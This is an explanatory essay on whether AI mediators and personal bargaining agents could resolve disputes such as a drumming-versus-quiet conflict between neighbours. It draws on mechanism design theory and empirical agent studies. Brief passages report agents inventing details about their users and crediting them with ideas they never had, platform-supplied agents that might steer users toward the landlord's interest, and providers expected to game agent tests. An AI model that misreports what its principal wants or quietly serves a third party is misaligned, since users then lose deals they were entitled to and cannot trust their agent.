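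Refusal protects him only against errors that hurt him. If the system estimates that the panels are worth 120 to him instead of 140, he pays 30 instead of 40. He ends with 110 instead of 100, at Ana's expense, so he has no reason to point out the mistake.

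## How can the system learn what people want if they gain by exaggerating?

Every rule so far has relied on the figures in the table, which only Ana and Ben know. Suppose again that the wall can't take panels. The authority asks each neighbour what the evening is worth and gives it to whoever names the larger figure. If nobody has to pay, Ana has no reason to report 100. She reports 1,000, Ben answers with 10,000, and the authority still doesn't know who values the evening more.

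Whether people gain by overstating or understating their wishes depends on the rule. When the authority divides the nights so that both neighbours gain equally, whoever gains less from each night gets more of them, so people understate their wishes. If Ben claimed that quiet was worth 50 to him instead of 160, Ana's share of the nights would fall from 62% to 33%. Under Nash's rule, the scale of the figures doesn't affect the result, but a neighbour can still gain by overstating what they would get without a deal.

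### Charging people for the loss they cause

The best-known remedy is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which three economists developed between 1961 and 1973. It has three steps:

1. Each person reports what every outcome is worth to them.
2. The authority picks the outcome with the highest reported total.
3. Each person pays the difference between what the others could have had without them and what the others get now.

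If both neighbours are honest, Quiet wins by 160 to 100. Without Ben, Ana would have had Play, which is worth 100 to her, but now she gets 0. Ben therefore pays 100 and is still 60 better off. Ana's presence didn't change what Ben got, so she pays nothing.

Ben's report determines whether he wins, but Ana's report sets the price he pays. If he reported 1,000, he would still pay 100. If he reported 90, he would lose an evening of quiet that he would gladly have bought for 100. If quiet were worth only 70 to him, reporting 120 would win it at a loss of 30. He can never do better than telling the truth, even if Ana lies. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* proves this for any number of people. It also proves a version of a theorem by Bengt Holmström: under mild conditions, no other scheme, even one designed by a more intelligent AI, makes honesty everyone's best policy,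 always picks the option with the highest total value, and neither charges nor pays the losers.

### Where does the money go?

Giving Ben's 100 to Ana would compensate her for losing her drumming, but it would also let her own report set her compensation. If she guessed how high Ben would go, she could report 159 and receive 159. The money therefore has to go somewhere that neither neighbour's report can affect. If the authority destroys it, Ana ends with 0 and Ben with 60. A coin toss would have given them 50 and 80 on average, without needing any reports.

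Panels hardly reduce the waste. If the authority can buy them for 60, it picks Soundproof. Ben would have had 160 without Ana but now has 140 minus the 60 for the panels, so Ana pays the difference of 80. Likewise, Ben pays 70. The authority collects 150, spends 60 and can't return the remaining 90. Ana keeps 10 and Ben keeps 70, which is what each would have if the other held the right and the law let them override it by paying damages.

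A city could swap this building's surplus for another building's. Ana's refund would then depend only on strangers' disputes, and over many disputes the building would get most of its money back.

Collusion is harder to deal with. Ana could report 0, so that Ben gets quiet without paying, and privately take 50 from him. Or she could register a fictional flatmate and report 200 under each name. Play would then win by 400 to 160. Removing either name would still leave 200 for Play, so neither changes the outcome and neither pays. Ausubel and Milgrom describe the same trick in an auction of two radio licences. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair, and two others would each pay $0.5 billion for a single licence. If those two each bid $2 billion instead, they win both licences and pay nothing. A governing AI that used this mechanism would need a reliable way to tell real residents from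 invented ones.

### The limit on voluntary deals

So far the authority could impose the outcome, but if Ana holds the right to drum, she can refuse any deal, and the budget problem is reversed. Ben should pay Ana's figure of 100 and Ana should receive Ben's figure of 160, so that neither sets their own price. Someone else must supply the missing 60, which is the entire gain from the deal. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other scheme avoids the problem.

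Their theorem concerns one owner, one possible buyer and one indivisible item. Each person knows their own value for the item and treats the other's as a random draw, independent of their own. Every value within each person's range is possible and the two ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile. An extra unit of money is worth the same to each person however much they have. Either can refuse to take part if they expect to lose, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure produces a trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the owner does.

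In the standard example, both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gap of size *d* in the buyer's favour has probability density 1 − *d*, so the average gain if every worthwhile trade took place is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 0 to 1, = 1/6

The best feasible scheme trades only when the buyer's value exceeds the owner's by at least 1/4. Starting the same integral at 1/4 gives 9/64, about 84% of 1/6. The scheme misses 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those are the deals with the smallest gains.

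A simple form of bargaining achieves this. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose Ana and Ben each know only that the other's value lies somewhere between 0 and 200 a month. With the strategies that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, Ana asks for about 117 to give up drumming, which is worth 100 to her, and Ben offers about 123 for quiet, which is worth 160 to him. They settle at 120. If quiet were worth 140 to Ben, he would offer 110 and they would not trade, although any price between 100 and 140 would suit them both. Both exaggerate, but neither could do better by being more honest while the other bargains this way. An official price fixed at 100 would remove the reason to exaggerate, since each side would only accept or refuse it, but it would capture only 75% of the possible gain.

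### Why faster negotiators do not escape

Marro writes in *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* that AI agents can agree in seconds on contracts that would take people months to negotiate, and can enforce them as computer code. This reduces transaction costs, but the theorem holds even without them.

Myerson and Satterthwaite use the revelation principle to cover every possible procedure at once. Instead of any bargaining, however long, in which each side follows its best strategy given the other's, a coordinator could privately ask both sides for their values, work out what each would have done, and carry out the result. If Ben could gain by lying to the coordinator, he could also have gained in the original bargaining by acting as though he had a different value, so he wasn't following his best strategy. Honest reports to a coordinator can therefore achieve whatever bargaining can,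 and the theorem shows that such reports can't capture every gain. Exchanging a million offers a second doesn't remove this limit, because a more capable agent for Ben is also better at hiding his true value of 160. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between AI models, in which even the strongest left some gains unrealised.

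Changing the premises does help. Schottmüller (2023), in *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade*, cites a 1987 result that full efficiency becomes possible when the two people share ownership more evenly from the start. If Ana had the right to drum on half the nights and Ben had the right to quiet on the other half, neither would know beforehand whether they would buy or sell nights. Exaggerating could then backfire, because stating a high value helps a seller but hurts a buyer. Ayres and Talley, in *Solomonic Bargaining*, propose dividing legal entitlements to make this kind of trade easier. A governing AI would therefore have a reason other than fairness to split the evenings. The premise about money also matters, since *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) shows that two people can often trade efficiently without money, provided their preferences do not depend too strongly on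 what they alone know.

### When everybody has to agree

Suppose Ana's band wants to rehearse in the courtyard and needs every resident's consent. Each resident would lose between 0 and 20 a month, with every figure equally likely, and only that resident knows how much. The band can pay each resident 15. The average loss is 10, so in a building of 50 people the rehearsals are almost certainly worth more than the residents' total loss.

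Each resident has a 75% chance of finding 15 acceptable. Even though nobody is bluffing or greedy, the chance that everyone finds it acceptable is 56% with two residents, about 6% with ten, and less than one in a million with 50. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved under very mild conditions that when everyone must agree and their values are private and independent, the chance of reaching an efficient agreement falls towards zero as the group grows. Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, add that removing people's reasons to lie does not solve this. An offer that everyone is sure to accept must cover the largest loss anyone could have, which here is 20.

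In a company takeover, an owner may hold out for a different reason, hoping to profit once everyone else has sold. *A General Theory of Holdouts* (Yu, 2025) finds that a buyer can prevent this by requiring unanimity, but only if people believe the buyer would call off the deal. The band could make the same threat, but a resident who loses 18 and is offered 15 would still refuse.

Kominers and Weyl would take away the individual veto. Each resident would receive a fixed share of the band's offer, here 15, and the rehearsals would go ahead if the reported losses totaled less than the whole offer. Anyone whose report reversed the decision would pay for what the others lost as a result. Blocking the rehearsals would cost a resident about 245, because each of the other 49 gains 5 on average. The resident who loses 18 would therefore take the 15 and put up with the noise. This scheme approaches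 full efficiency as the group grows, but only by making some people accept less than they would have agreed to.

### A bargaining club and a charge on high prices

Krier wants AI agents to bargain over such disputes, and he hopes to deal with holdouts without taking away people's property rights. His first remedy is a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software combines the figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. He argues that members then do best by being honest, because inflating a figure might make the deal fail and everyone receives the same clearing price anyway.

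If three residents would lose 4, 8 and 18, they would all accept the same payment only if it were at least 18, so the club asks the band for 54. If the band can pay only 45, the deal fails, even though everyone was honest and the losses total just 30. If the band can pay 75, the resident who loses 18 could claim to lose 22. The club would then ask for 66, the band would accept, and each member would receive 4 more. Krier's claim is right about the other two residents, whose figures don't affect the price, but in a club like this someone's figure always does.

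If the band named the price instead, members would only have to say yes or no, and they could answer honestly without losing by it. But as in the courtyard, one refusal among 50 would be enough to block the deal. If the club could accept on behalf of unwilling members, a resident who expected to lose by the deal would report 1,000, unless there was a charge for reversing the decision. The club does prevent members from each adding a separate margin to the price. But even if it behaved as a single owner, it wouldn't know the buyer's value, so the limit on voluntary deals would still apply.

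Krier's second remedy is a charge on people who keep naming very high prices. They would regularly pay a percentage of the price they claim, as in the self-assessed property tax that the economist Arnold Harberger proposed. Krier describes only the charge, but economists usually add a duty to sell to anyone who meets the declared price. Without that duty, Ana could declare a price of 1, pay almost nothing and refuse every offer.

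Suppose Ana values her evenings at 100 a month and must post a price at which she will sell them to anyone. One buyer comes each month, equally likely to value them at any amount between 0 and 200. With no charge, her best price is 150. A monthly charge of 50% of the posted price lowers her best price to 100, her true value. Under the same charge, another drummer who values his evenings at 160 would do best to post 130, and might have to sell at a loss of 30. Posting the true value is the best choice only when the percentage charged equals the chance that the buyer would pay that value, which is 50% for Ana and 20% for the other drummer. No single rate makes both honest, and to set the right rate for each, the system would need to know the values it is trying to discover. The charge would also cost Ana 50 a month for a right she already had.

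Krier adds that people who veto a project should reimburse everyone who loses from the veto. This resembles Kominers and Weyl's charge, except that the money goes to the people who report the losses. They would have the same reason to exaggerate that Ana had when Ben's payment was going to her.

### Watching instead of asking

A system that already knew people's values would not have to ask for them. It could get some idea of what quiet is worth to Ben from his sleep record, the nights he spends at his sister's and the money he has spent on earplugs. For Ana, it could look at how often she plays when nobody objects and what she once paid to rent a studio. If it knew that the evening was worth 100 to her and 160 to him, it could propose a price of 130, and each would gain 30. The theorem wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only when values are private.

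Rough knowledge can be enough. If the evidence placed Ana's value between 80 and 120 and Ben's between 130 and 190, the ranges would no longer overlap, and a price of 125 would suit them both whatever their exact values were.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, found that an AI mediator given everyone's exact values arranged nearly optimal trades. But when the agents bidding in an auction saw everyone's exact values, rather than only how those values ranked, buyers generally offered less and sellers asked for more. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the bidders, the realised gains fell from 94.6% of the maximum to 64.1%. A system that worked out Ana's and Ben's figures would therefore do better not to disclose them.

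Language models are still uneven at working out what individuals want. *Synthetic Personalities (2026)* reports results from a survey of 2,058 Americans, each given about 500 questions. Models that had seen a person's earlier answers predicted new ones with about 72% accuracy, or 88% when measured against how consistently people repeated their own answers. But a model could do well by giving the average answer to each question, without knowing anything about Ben in particular. *Item-Mean Surrogates (2026)* argues that richer descriptions of people don't make models faithful to individuals.

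Preferences are harder to learn from conversations than from surveys. In *CUPID (2025)*, models had to work out from a user's past sessions which preference applied to a new request. None scored above 60% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented preferences, and most scored below 50%. They often relied on the most recent sessions, and some made preferences up. Showing them only the relevant sessions raised the scores by 20 to 30 points. Newer models may do better, but the task was easier than resolving a dispute because the users had no reason to mislead anyone.

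Even a perfect record of behaviour can mislead. Ben may sleep through the drumming only because he takes pills he would rather do without. If he never books a hotel, perhaps the noise doesn't bother him, or perhaps he can't afford one. Ana may have played little this year because she hurt her wrist.

People will also change their behaviour once they know that it counts. Ana might drum on evenings when she would rather read, because a gap in her record would weaken her claim, and Ben might spend a night on the sofa so that the sensor records it. Their behaviour then becomes another way to report how much they value something. If it is easy to fake, the revelation principle applies to it as it does to any other bargaining move, and so does the earlier limit. If faking it requires a real sacrifice, the record is more reliable, but people will lose sleep just to support their claims. Data collected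 before anyone knew how it would be used would be less distorted, but the system can collect such data only once, because people will then expect their behaviour to count.

People would also lose privacy. Krier suggests using zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, and differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Ben's agent could prove that it had calculated his figure from his sleep record by an agreed formula, without showing anyone the record. But a device in his bedroom would still have to make the record, and the proof could not show whether he was faking. The figure is also sensitive, because anyone who learned that Ben would pay up to 160 could charge him 159.

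Making observation voluntary would protect people less than it seems. Residents with large losses would gladly share their data, so the system would reasonably assume that those who refused had smaller losses. The refusers with the largest losses would then have reason to share too, and this would continue until almost everyone had a sensor by the bed.

For two neighbours this is a large sacrifice for a small benefit. In the standard example, perfect knowledge would add only the last 16% of the possible gain. It would add far more where hundreds of people must agree, because they almost never all consent voluntarily. But the system needs only the residents' total loss to decide whether the courtyard rehearsals are worthwhile, and it could estimate that from an anonymous sample without learning what any one resident does at night.

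## Can people's own AI agents bargain disputes away?

If an AI system worked only for Ben, he might tell it things he would hide from an authority, such as how much drumming he could put up with and what he would pay to avoid it. The system could use this information to get him a good deal from Ana. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes giving everyone such a personal agent. He thinks millions of them, negotiating with each other, could settle many of the conflicts that now end in blanket bans or political fights.

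### Prices for noise and fumes

In Krier's proposal, a personal agent learns from conversation and experience what its user will tolerate. For example, the user might accept loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, or share a car to work if the detour took less than ten minutes. The agent passes these terms to other people's agents, which have their own terms, and the agents negotiate trades.

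One of his examples is a street where a child with asthma lives. The family's agent posts a high price for diesel trucks to enter. A delivery truck's agent compares this price with the cost of another route, and either pays the family and their neighbours or goes round. If a neighbour in labour has to get to hospital, the residents' agents drop the price to zero or below, because the residents want her to get through. Noise limits could work similarly, tightening while a newborn sleeps and relaxing afterwards, without residents having to wait years for a council vote.

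Krier doesn't want money to decide everything, so on questions about what kind of place a community should be, agents would cast equal votes for their principals. But someone has to decide which questions go to a vote, and his own examples don't make the line clear. He would put neighbourhood character to a vote, yet he treats an ugly new building in a residential area as a matter of price, with the developer looking for a sum that every homeowner will accept. The choice between voting and bargaining can decide the result. Suppose six of the ten households in a building slightly dislike a drummer's practice, and each would accept 2 a month to put up with it. The drummer could buy their consent for 12 a month but would lose a vote by six to four. Voting also can't settle a dispute that affects only Ana and Ben, because they would tie.

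The state keeps a smaller job, which Krier calls "framework guarantor". It defines property rights, enforces contracts and punishes crime, so if the trucking company agreed to a fee and then refused to pay, a court would enforce the agreement. The state also forbids acts that no payment could make up for, such as releasing a deadly pathogen. Each agent advocates for its principal within the limits of the law and its provider's terms of service. Ana's agent could therefore threaten that she will drum until three in the morning, unless the law or the provider ruled that out.

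Krier expects this state to be gradually automated, so his proposal would still need a governing AI, though only as an enforcer. He also discusses a problem he credits to the economist Daron Acemoglu, which is that rulers can break any bargain they make with citizens because there is no higher court to hold them to it. Krier hopes that public records of deals and automated audits would deter a government from cheating, but a government that meant to cheat would also want to control the audits.

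### What cheaper deals would change

Suppose reaching and enforcing a deal costs the neighbours 20 a month. They still install the panels if Ana has the right to drum, because the gain is 70, but not if Ben has the right to quiet, because the gain is then only 10.

If personal agents can do the same work for 1, the net gain is 69 when Ana has the right and 9 when Ben does, so the neighbours install the panels either way. The table is based on the assumption that they split any net gain equally.

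| Who holds the right | Cost of making a deal | Result | Ana | Ben | Joint value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | Soundproof | 125 | 25 | 150 |
| Ana | 1 | Soundproof | 134.5 | 34.5 | 169 |
| Ben | 20 | Quiet | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Ben | 1 | Soundproof | 4.5 | 164.5 | 169 |

The agents add 19 a month in one case and 9 in the other. They don't reduce the dispute over who should hold the right, because holding it is still worth 130 a month to either neighbour.

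Agents make the most difference to small deals, because people already make time or hire a lawyer for large ones. Suppose Ben has the right, and Ana's old band is visiting on a Saturday. Playing that evening is worth 12 to her, and Ben, who has Sunday off, would accept 5. Hardly anyone would negotiate with a neighbour for a gain of 7, but two agents could agree on a price in seconds. Krier expects people to adopt agents for matters of about this size, such as the office thermostat and household chores, before trusting them with a city's planning disputes.

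Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, give economic reasons to expect such savings. Learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and checking compliance take up people's time, and an AI agent can potentially do all of it at very little cost. It can also conduct many negotiations at once and start them early, as in their example of an agent that begins negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026. Agents can also ask awkward questions. A job applicant may be afraid to ask about maternity leave, but if all applicants' agents routinely ask every lawful question, asking reveals nothing about the applicant. Similarly, Ben's agent could ask what Ana would want in exchange for a quiet week without making Ben look like a complainer.

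Most of Shahidi and colleagues' examples come from online shopping and hiring, where someone who dislikes an offer can look for another, but Ben can buy quiet only from Ana. Easier negotiation also gives neither agent a reason to be honest about its principal's figures, so some worthwhile deals will still fail. The researchers leave the overall effect on people's welfare as an open empirical question.

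### Who can afford a good agent?

A personal agent can't help Ben pay for panels if he has no money to spare. Krier answers that agents can organise poor communities. If a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could quickly form a coalition and name one price for all of them. This would stop the factory from playing residents off against each other. But if most of them need cash badly, even their joint price may be low compared with the harm to their health.

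The agents cost money too. Krier suggests that governments or charities could provide a basic agent to people who can't afford one, much as courts provide public defenders. Or they could hand out vouchers, like those Swedish families use for schools. He would be generous with credits for voting, health care and education, but not for quarrels over garage parking or lawn ornaments. A dispute about drumming looks more like the parking quarrel, so Ana might have to pay for her own agent. As an alternative, he suggests an allowance of computing power that people could use for anything, including a dispute like Ana's.

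He doesn't expect the gap between rich and poor to last, because software gets cheaper and a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. But Shahidi and colleagues point out that if an agent negotiates better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes of the deal, although they expect the benefit of extra computing to shrink at some point. How much the gap matters depends on how a better agent uses its ability. If it only finds better deals, Ben has no reason to mind that Ana can afford one.

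### Do stronger agents enlarge the total or take a larger share?

More capable AI agents increased the joint gain and also took more of it from weaker ones in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. More than 30 language models played over 5,000 games of three kinds: dividing up items, bargaining over a treaty, and choosing public projects for a shared budget. The games varied in how capable the models were, how many took part (up to ten), and how far their interests conflicted. Play changed from fair to exploitative within the capability range of current leading models.

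This can leave the weaker side worse off than if nobody had used an agent. Suppose Ana has the right to drum. When the neighbours bargain for themselves at a cost of 20, Ben gains 25. With agents the total gain rises to 69, but if Ana's agent is much stronger and secures 70% of it, Ben gains only about 21. He needs at least 36% of the gain to do better than he would in person. If Ben has the right, he is in less danger, because there is no deal without agents and any share of the 9 gained with them leaves both neighbours better off.

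Two of the paper's results are more reassuring. Inequality between agents did less harm in treaty bargaining than in the other games, so the form of a negotiation can give weaker parties some protection. Letting a model reason longer also did not reliably improve its results, so a rich principal may not get better terms just by paying for more thinking. A voucher would still have to be enough to buy a model about as capable as the other side's.

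Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested unequal agents with real belongings. In December 2025, the company recruited 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each of their agents $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals were carried out, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees exchanged the goods in person.

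The researchers ran the market four times in parallel. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best at the time. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle in a run where Opus was selling it and $38 in a run where Haiku was. These price differences only moved money from one employee to another. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each, but some of those deals may have come at the expense of Haiku users.

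The participants barely noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This casts doubt on Krier's expectation that people in a competitive market will quickly identify bad agents and abandon them. If Ben gains 21, he can see that he is better off than before, but not that another agent would have got him 34. He could find that out from published tests. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for such tests, and they also expect providers to try to game them.

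An agent may also serve interests other than its user's. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its users. If Ana and Ben's landlord supplied both of their agents, the agents would be free and well informed about the building, but they might steer the neighbours towards whichever deal cost the landlord least.

### Choosing an agent by its rank

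*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that Ben could protect himself by picking a model near the top of a league table. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a buyer and a seller bargained over a quantity and a payment, and only the buyer knew how well the product was likely to sell. The models reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gain, before counting the cost of delay.

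The agents were slow by the standard of bargaining theory, taking about three rounds where ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25 on average. As a stress test, the researchers added a penalty for each round, and the delay used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gain. Two agents that settle a drumming dispute in seconds would lose almost nothing by taking an extra round.

More capable models created more value, with the top tier reaching 98.9% of the possible gain and the bottom tier 91.0%. But who got the larger share was easier to predict from a model's maker than from its capability. When models from the same company bargained with each other, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI, 50% for Google and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's top model was highly capable, yet when it sold to other companies' models it kept only 27%, the worst result of any seller in these matches. If Ben's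 agent did as badly in his dispute with Ana, he would gain about 19, less than he could have got in person.

The weakest models made a more basic mistake, accepting contracts that lost money. One side did so in 19.2% of their negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the top. Liang and Xu recommend that firms using weaker models have software check every contract for a profit before the agent can sign. Such a check is harder for neighbours. If Ana has the right to drum, Ben can pay for the panels and give her up to 80 without ending up worse off than with the noise. An agent that agreed to 90 would harm him, but a check would catch the mistake only if it was given the 140 that the panels are worth to him. A firm can work out this kind of figure from its accounts, but Ben's agent would have to get it from him or guess.

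Each agent's prompt stated how patient it was, and the other side knew this too. These patience settings affected the split more than anything else the researchers varied, accounting for 90% of the variation in shares that the design could explain. Principals can choose any setting, however much waiting actually harms them. Ben could tell his agent to act as though he could wait all year, but if Ana has the right to drum, he will keep losing sleep to her drumming while the agents negotiate.

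### The person behind the agent

Even if everyone had the same model, some people would instruct it better than others. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for agents negotiating over a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 for it elsewhere, and the buyer could get a similar car from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Each participant wrote one set of instructions for buying and another for selling, and could test them as often as they liked. Participants' bonuses depended only on how much their agents gained, so everyone had the same goal.

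The agents' results differed for reasons other than the model's randomness. Measured traits of the people who wrote the instructions, such as demographics and personality, explained about 17% of the variation, and the content of the instructions explained about 63%. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk that Imas gave under the same title, reports that differences between individuals accounted for 73% in total. People who negotiated the same sale in person mostly split the gain evenly, while the agents' results were spread at least as widely. The difference between men's and women's results also reversed when agents bargained for them. Imas and colleagues call the ability to get an agent to serve one's goals "machine fluency" and warn that it may become a new source of inequality.

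They also found that better models made little difference, which seems to contradict Project Deal. In that experiment, the model mattered, but instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for sellers' asking prices. The different set-ups may explain much of this. Participants in the car experiment wrote a detailed strategy for one known product and could revise it after each test. Anthropic's employees had a short interview and could not revise their instructions, so those instructions could make less difference. If that is right, an agent that interviews its principal well could reduce the advantage of people who are good at writing prompts. Ana and Ben's results might then depend more on the quality of the model, which a subsidy can equalise more easily than it can equalise skill at giving instructions.

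Telling an agent to be tough may not even be wise. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports that in a large competition between AI negotiating agents, those that showed warmth were more likely to reach deals and tended to get more value. Long conversations, which were linked to dominance, tended to end without a deal. These are correlations, but warmth suits neighbours, who have to go on sharing a wall after the deal.

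### How much to leave to the agent

People could keep more control by using AI for advice and making the offers themselves. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared this with letting AI trade for them. In 81 groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. Every group played three games of nine turns, each with a different kind of optional help from the same model. An advisor suggested moves that the player could change, a coach commented on the player's draft moves, and a delegate made moves that the player could not veto.

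When asked what they would choose for another game, 44% of players chose the advisor, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach, and the rest no AI. But only the delegate seemed to raise the groups' gains. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had captured about 54% of the possible gain. Access to the delegate added about 8 percentage points, compared with 1 for the advisor and 3 for the coach. The delegate's effect was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for making three comparisons.

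Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players changed 29% of the proposals they requested from the advisor, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. Only 30.5% revised their offers after hearing from the coach. On their own, people preferred cautious swaps that looked even, such as one chip for one. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) similarly found that people stuck to exchanges that seemed fair, while language models made concessions to get their offers accepted. Time pressure may also have favoured the delegate, because the model took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn, which left players less time to consider its advice.

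In the game, the researchers told the players what each chip was worth, so whenever someone overruled good advice and gained less, it counted as a loss. In a real dispute like Ana's, nobody has told the agent what her evenings are worth. If it proposes that she give up Thursdays and she changes this to Tuesdays, she may be correcting its mistake about which evenings matter to her. A cautious, even offer can also show goodwill, which helps over years of living next door to Ben but gains a player nothing in nine turns among strangers.

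Agents' mistakes are another reason to keep people involved. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which users lost out because their agents made errors, even though the agents had no reason to betray them. It favours agents that assist with high-stakes decisions over agents that make them. Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent drafts a deal and carries it out unless its user vetoes it within a set time. This would work for a single drumming deal, but if Ana's agent made thirty small deals a week, she would either spend her evenings checking them or let them go through unchecked.

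People who never used the AI for proposals also seemed to benefit from playing in games where it was available. They gained 21.6% more than players in the earlier groups without AI, and slightly more than the people in their own games who did use it. So agents don't necessarily exploit people who bargain for themselves. However, players chose whether to use the AI, and those who didn't may have been better at the game.

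### When asking costs nothing

In a building where everyone has an agent, Ana might receive requests about her drums, her footsteps, her cooking and the way she closes her door, all on the same morning. Each request would be easy to send and reasonable on its own. Shahidi and colleagues describe this kind of congestion in hiring, where AI makes it easy to tailor an application to every job, and employers then struggle to find the right candidate among so many. Ana's agent could answer most of the requests, but only as well as it knew her, and it would have to ask her about the rest.

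A reader of Krier's essay objects in a comment that some transaction costs are useful because people reveal what they really want by overcoming them. If Ben gets out of bed at midnight and knocks on Ana's door, she learns that the noise matters to him. She learns much less from a message sent by his agent, because the agent might send the same message about a noise he hardly notices.

Shahidi and colleagues expect online platforms to bring back some friction, for example by charging people to post. A building could charge for each request and put the money towards repairs, whereas an hour spent arguing in the hallway is wasted. But the charge would have to be small. If Ben has the right to quiet, the panels yield a gain of only 9 with cheap agents, so a charge of 20 a month would prevent the deal that the agents had made possible. A flat charge also deters a rich complainer less than a poor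 one, so it is an unreliable measure of who minds more.

Keeping votes equal would require a different safeguard, because one person could vote through a hundred agents. Shahidi and colleagues discuss systems that prove someone is a unique human being, including one that scans the iris. Such systems can protect privacy, but they work well only if nearly everyone joins.

### A village with 239 agents

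In a June 2026 trial at Edge Esmeralda, a month-long gathering in Northern California, residents set up 239 personal AI agents that could search the calendar, book places at events, remember their users' interests and negotiate with one another. Cosmos Institute, which also published Krier's essay, helped to run the trial, and its *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened* describes the results.

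The agents negotiated over whom residents should meet. Residents told their agents 505 things they wanted, such as a co-founder, advice or a home for a large dog, and the matching system found 9,688 possible connections. The agents held 11,593 negotiation sessions, in which they could ask questions, demand evidence, suggest a better reason to meet, or refuse. 82% of the sessions ended within two exchanges. The system proposed 572 introductions to residents, and 147 led to a conversation. For the connections that people accepted, the agents' median session lasted 4.9 seconds, but it took a median of 20 hours for both people to say yes, so most of the delay came from waiting for people.

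This tested introductions and funding more than disputes. If two agents decide against an introduction, the people they represent are no worse off than before, but Ana and Ben don't have the option of not meeting. The residents were also unusually keen on technology, and about twenty wrote their own negotiating policies without anyone suggesting it.

The funding trial came closer to a conflict, because money for one project left less for the others. Residents created 82 AI personas called Sims and gave them values and a style of speaking. In each of ten rounds, the participating Sims estimated how much value each proposal would produce at different levels of funding, and software combined their estimates to allocate $1,000. The $10,000 went to projects that included a sauna, a study of trauma and a bucket hat made from recycled fishing nets. The process was closer to adding up preferences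 than to bargaining. Residents did not confirm the result before it went on the public record. One resident said their Sim had voted much as they would have, while another had to correct a vote.

The organisers now think people need ways to approve, correct and withdraw decisions that agents make in their name. They also worry about what people lose when agents take part in public life for them. Someone whose agent votes for them may read fewer proposals and hear fewer opposing arguments. Similarly, if Ana's and Ben's agents settle all their disputes, Ana may never learn why Ben gets up before dawn.

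The agents' knowledge of their principals was unreliable. One early tester's agent invented details in its summary of the tester, and some agents credited their principals with ideas they had never had. Such errors would be more serious in a dispute. If Ben's agent wrongly believed that he liked percussion, it might accept very little for giving up his quiet, and Ana's agent would have no reason to question the offer.

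Helpful agents also created problems for the village as a whole. Residents received more promising invitations than they could accept, and four or five people asked to meet one resident after a single talk. The agents also used up their shared computing credits, even though each was only serving the person it represented. Each agent's use left less for everyone else, which is the kind of externality Krier wants agents to price, but the agents in the village negotiated only over introductions, not over credits.

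## Would people accept a settlement from an AI mediator or judge?

If Ana's and Ben's agents can't agree on a price, the neighbours can turn to a third party. Ana can refuse a mediator's terms, but an adjudicator, such as a judge or arbitrator, makes a decision that binds her even if she loses. People are more willing to obey such a decision if they think the procedure was fair.

### How the Habermas Machine works

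Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that looks for a statement people with different views can all endorse. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas, who stressed the importance of communication in reaching consensus. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that it works like a simulated election:

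1. Each member of a group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a number of candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express what the group has in common.
3. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner or a few of the top candidates.
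5. Members criticise the winning statement, and the machine drafts new versions and runs the election again.

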